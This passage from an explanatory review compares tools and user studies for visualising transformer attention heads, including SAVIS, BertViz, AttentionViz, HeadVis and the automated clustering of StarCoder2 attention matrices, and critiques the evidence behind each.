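For the comparison, Gemma 7B, a 2024 model, rated whether each of 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews expressed qualities such as trust. Twenty participants then had an hour for each set of texts to find errors and revise the prompt to prevent them. The conditions were SAVIS, BertViz (Vig's tool with connecting lines), SAVIS and BertViz together, Dodrio (an interactive tool from 2021), and no display. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the comments and the second is for the reviews.

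| Tool | Errors found | Minutes per error | Gemma's accuracy afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.5% / 85.0% |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.3% / 83.7% |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.8% / 87.7% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.8% / 84.5% |
| No display | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.1% / 83.1% |

Gemma's accuracy before any changes was 77.5% on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews. The last column shows how well Gemma did with the participants' new prompts, not how accurately the participants read the displays.

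People did better with SAVIS than with BertViz, and best with both. Accuracy was less than one percentage point higher with SAVIS than with Dodrio, and Seo and colleagues report no significance tests. The first two columns also measure nearly the same thing, because the number of errors multiplied by the minutes per error is roughly the hour that people had.

Without a display, people found fewer than two errors in an hour, which is surprisingly few given that Gemma's first ratings of the comments contained 90 mistakes. The paper doesn't define "error", so perhaps one counted only if the participant could name its cause. If the cause had to be something visible in the attention weights, people without a display had little chance of naming it.

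The number of people behind each figure is also unclear. Seo and colleagues describe the figures as averages from 20 participants, but testing all five conditions on both sets of texts would have taken each person ten hours. All 40 accuracy figures in the paper's breakdown by quality correspond to a whole or half number of documents, which is always true of an average of two results but would rarely be true of an average of 20. The error counts, such as 7.2, can't be averages of only two people, so the columns may be based on different numbers of participants.

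In a separate case study, public relations practitioners noticed that a supportive opening sentence had a score of only 0.06 when Gemma gave its rating. They changed the prompt so that Gemma reasoned in steps, and accuracy on the comments rose from 77.5% to 94%. Asking a model to reason in steps often helps anyway, so SAVIS may account for only part of the gain. The paper also doesn't mention testing the new prompts on separate texts.

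### Connecting lines or a matrix

Vig supported BertViz with examples of its use, and Seo and colleagues compared whole tools, so neither study shows whether people read lines better than a matrix. Experiments on how people read displays of networks come closer to answering this, because a head's weights form a network with tokens as nodes and weights as links.

Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, 2004) compared matrices with diagrams in which each node is one dot and lines connect the dots. People answered seven kinds of question about random networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. In a later summary, Fekete (2014) recommends the line diagrams for networks of 20 nodes with few links and matrices for larger or denser ones, except for finding a path through several nodes, where matrices had no advantage at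 larger sizes.

BertViz uses a different kind of line diagram, which lists every token twice, in two columns. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, tested this layout against node-link diagrams and matrices with 150 crowdworkers, each of whom saw only one of the three. Three tasks used networks of about 500 nodes: recognising the type of network, finding clusters and estimating the number of links. The other two tasks, one of which was comparing a node's incoming and outgoing links, used networks of 50 and 20 nodes. The two-column layout was good for showing a network's overall structure, but matrices were the most reliable across all the tasks.

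The table matches these results to questions about a single head.

| What a reviewer wants to know | Similar network task | What the experiments favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does "physics" draw on "She"? | Find a link between two nodes | Lines for about 20 tokens with few links, otherwise a matrix |
| Which token is the sink? | Find the most connected node | The same |
| Is there a diagonal or another overall pattern? | Recognise the type of network | Two columns of lines or a matrix |
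| Which tokens connect "She" to the last word? | Find a path | Lines between single dots |

BertViz probably lacks the advantage that other line diagrams have for finding paths. Abdelaal and colleagues explain that a viewer who follows a line to the right-hand column then has to find the same node again on the left. DeRose and colleagues designed their rings for tracing attention through layers, but no one has measured how well people do this with them.

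Attention networks are also much denser than the ones in these experiments. The densest networks in the 2022 study had 32 links per node, or about 16,000 links between 500 nodes. In a left-to-right model, one head computes 125,250 weights for 500 tokens, nearly eight times as many. The links in the experiments were either present or absent, whereas a reviewer has to judge how thick a line is or how dark a cell is. With so many links, a tool that draws lines has to hide the weak ones or show one token's lines at a time, as BertViz does when the user selects a token. For anything longer than a short sentence, it seems safer to show the whole head as a matrix and use lines only to check a single word.

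### A map of queries and keys

Lines and matrices show one text at a time. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed *AttentionViz* to show how a head behaves across many texts. They studied BERT, GPT-2 and the 2020 image model ViT, each with 144 heads. For the language models, each map covered 200 sentences.

The map shows the queries and keys from which a head computes its weights. Each query or key in these models is a list of 64 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in 64 dimensions. A projection method such as t-SNE, designed to keep neighbouring points together, then maps these points into two dimensions. Queries are green and keys are pink, and a query should appear near the keys with which it has high scores.

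Queries and keys sometimes formed two separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues adjusted the points before flattening them. They moved all the keys so that both clouds had the same centre. This adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the weights. For example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Yeh and colleagues also multiplied the queries by a constant and divided the keys by it, which doesn't change the scores.

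After these adjustments, distance predicted the scores fairly well. The average rank correlation between them was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher scores. But the calculation used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It also apparently compared the full vectors, so the correlations don't reflect the distortion from flattening them.

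A key can be closer to the query in cosine distance than another key and still get a lower score. For example, if the query is (1, 0) and the two keys are (1, 0) and (3, 3), the first key points in the same direction as the query, so its cosine distance is 0, and its score is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The second key is at an angle of 45 degrees to the query, but its score is 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3 because it is longer. If these are the only two tokens, and we ignore the division by a constant, the more distant key gets a weight of 0.88.

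Distance on the map also can't show an attention weight, because the weight depends on the other tokens in the same sentence. Many of the keys near a query come from other sentences or, in GPT-2, from later in the same sentence, so the query can't attend to them. The map is better evidence of a head's general tendency, such as matching words with similar meanings, than of where the head attended in a particular text.

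Some heads in BERT's third layer produced spirals. Yeh and colleagues coloured the points in one spiral by their position in the sentence and found that the position increased towards the centre. They then looked at single sentences and saw that each token attended to the next one. They displayed these sentences as two columns of tokens joined by lines, rather than as a heatmap, because lines seemed easier to read in longer sentences, but they did not test this.

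Before designing the tool, the researchers interviewed five machine learning specialists. They later showed a demonstration and some of their findings to two of these specialists and two new people, a researcher on how models work and a doctoral student in vision science. Several of the four considered the overview of all the heads the most novel and valuable part. Three immediately noticed the spirals, and two noticed without help that many GPT-2 heads put most of their attention on the first token. One distrusted the distortion from projection methods and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another worried that showing all the heads might be overwhelming.

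The interviews suggest that specialists notice striking shapes and want an overview. They can't show whether specialists interpret the shapes correctly, because nobody had to answer questions with known answers and the designers had already explained some of their own interpretations.

### From one head's examples to a rule

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also look at one head across many texts, but they test their interpretations on new sentences. Anthropic published their tool for finding out what a head does in May 2026. Most of their examples come from Claude Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model.

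They consider heads harder to draw than neurons, the simpler units in other parts of a transformer. A neuron has one value per token, which a tool can show by colouring the text, but a head has a weight for every pair of tokens. A head also combines two mechanisms, one for where it draws information from and one for what it passes on. Finally, a head is "high rank", meaning it can match and pass on many independent kinds of information, whereas a neuron always adds the same vector in varying amounts.

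One head can do several unrelated jobs. An early head in Haiku 3.5 connects the two parts of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It also connects the pieces of long words and connects line breaks.

HeadVis begins with a scatter plot of all the heads, where the user can look for one with an extreme value on some measure. It then shows passages with each token coloured by the largest weight it gives to any other token. Hovering over a token shows where that weight goes. Other views list the tokens with the highest average attention, or break a score down into features, which are patterns in the model's internal numbers that researchers have linked to a meaning. Users can type in new sentences in Anthropic's own version but not in the open-source one.

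In one case study, Luger and colleagues investigated a head that mostly connected names of places, people and teams:

1. They looked at passages from the dataset. The head drew from "Knicks" on "Kidd" but not from "Nets" on "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. This counted against the obvious guess that the head connects teams with their players.
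2. They wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong. From "Europe", the head drew on Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.
3. They generated 185 sentences that named five cities and claimed they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of these, the country's name drew more on the foreign city than on any of the others. A head without any preference would do this about 20% of the time.
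4. They compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities. A country's query pointed away from its own cities' keys (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) and was unrelated to those of foreign cities (0.01), which explains the result in step 3.
5. They returned to a passage about a trip to Zambia, in which "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" had a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity.
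6. They replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

The last step supports the rule that the head ignores places that belong together, but the support is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. When Luger and colleagues tried 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. A typical substitution therefore removed more than two thirds of the weight, even though the new country did not match Zambia either. The researchers say they have explained only part of what the head does.

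These checks changed only the text, so they show what makes the head attend to a token but not whether the head affects the model's answers. Researchers would have to switch the head off or change its output to learn that, and the case study describes no such test.

A reviewer of the passage about Zambia might read the weight of 0.87 on "a" correctly and still dismiss it as noise, because the word itself has nothing to do with Zambia.

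Examples can also suggest a rule that is too broad. Both the displays and the features suggested that the head that connects the parts of years worked for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They measured the model's behaviour but report no user study of how well other people can use HeadVis.

### Sorting patterns automatically

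People can inspect only a few of the attention matrices that a large model produces. Katzy and colleagues sorted matrices into groups using their network, which also fills in hidden parts of matrices. They collected the matrices from StarCoder2 while it filled in missing Java code or processed random tokens. The largest version of StarCoder2 has 1,920 heads and produced 211 million matrices. At one per second, a person would need almost seven years to look at them all.

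The network turned each matrix into a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering program grouped similar lists separately for each head. Another program used these groups to predict whether StarCoder2's completion was correct. The predictions were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, since half the examples were correct. The patterns contain some information about errors, but not enough for a reviewer to rely on.

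Katzy and colleagues changed the model itself, which the HeadVis case study did not do. They switched off the heads that mattered most to the predictions and repeated 1,000 completions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been wrong. On the best task, this produced a net gain of 271 correct completions, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The gain might be smaller in normal use if the model started with fewer mistakes to correct. When they switched off hundreds of heads, the model lost all its correct completions.

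The method finds recurring patterns so that people don't have to search the matrices for them. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain the patterns, so people still have to decide what they mean. The researchers inspected examples from the groups by eye and compared them with descriptions in earlier research, such as the diagonal stripes of heads that continue a repeated sequence. They also noticed that the program had separated two similar patterns of squares because the squares differed in size.

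A simple measure can also miss part of what it is meant to find. HeadVis's score for heads that continue repeated sequences counts only exact repetitions. In one poem, a head drew from "gleam" at the line break after "dream", apparently because the words rhyme. Luger and colleagues found this by looking at the passage; the score would have missed it.

### Tests with trained reviewers

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test that checked trained auditors' readings of a current large model's attention against known answers. The closest study involved an older model and three specialists. *iScore* (Coscia, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who develop models that grade students' summaries. The tool displays attention weights from Longformer, a 2020 design for long texts, and shows how the grade changes when the tool alters the summary.

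The three specialists, who had helped design the tool, used it for a month. One improved a model's accuracy by three percentage points. In interviews, they said the attention views helped them see what the models attended to, but all three considered the altered summaries the most useful feature for building trust. Some grades fell by up to 90% when the first sentence was missing, which an attention weight can't show directly. Coscia and colleagues did not test whether the specialists read the attention views correctly.

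More recent evaluations can be just as small. In *ViT-Explainer*, Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) had six participants test a tool that explains image models. The researchers concluded that the tool is easy to learn and use, but these findings don't show how often its users are wrong.

In a stricter test, researchers could show auditors one head's attention on 50 texts, ask them to predict where the head will attend in a new text, and then run the model to check. An auditor who had studied the head that connects the parts of years would probably wrongly predict a strong weight for 1990. Such a test would measure whether people can infer a rule from a display, in addition to reading its values. Outside researchers could run it on Gemma 3, an open-weight model for which Luger and colleagues provide a HeadVis demonstration.
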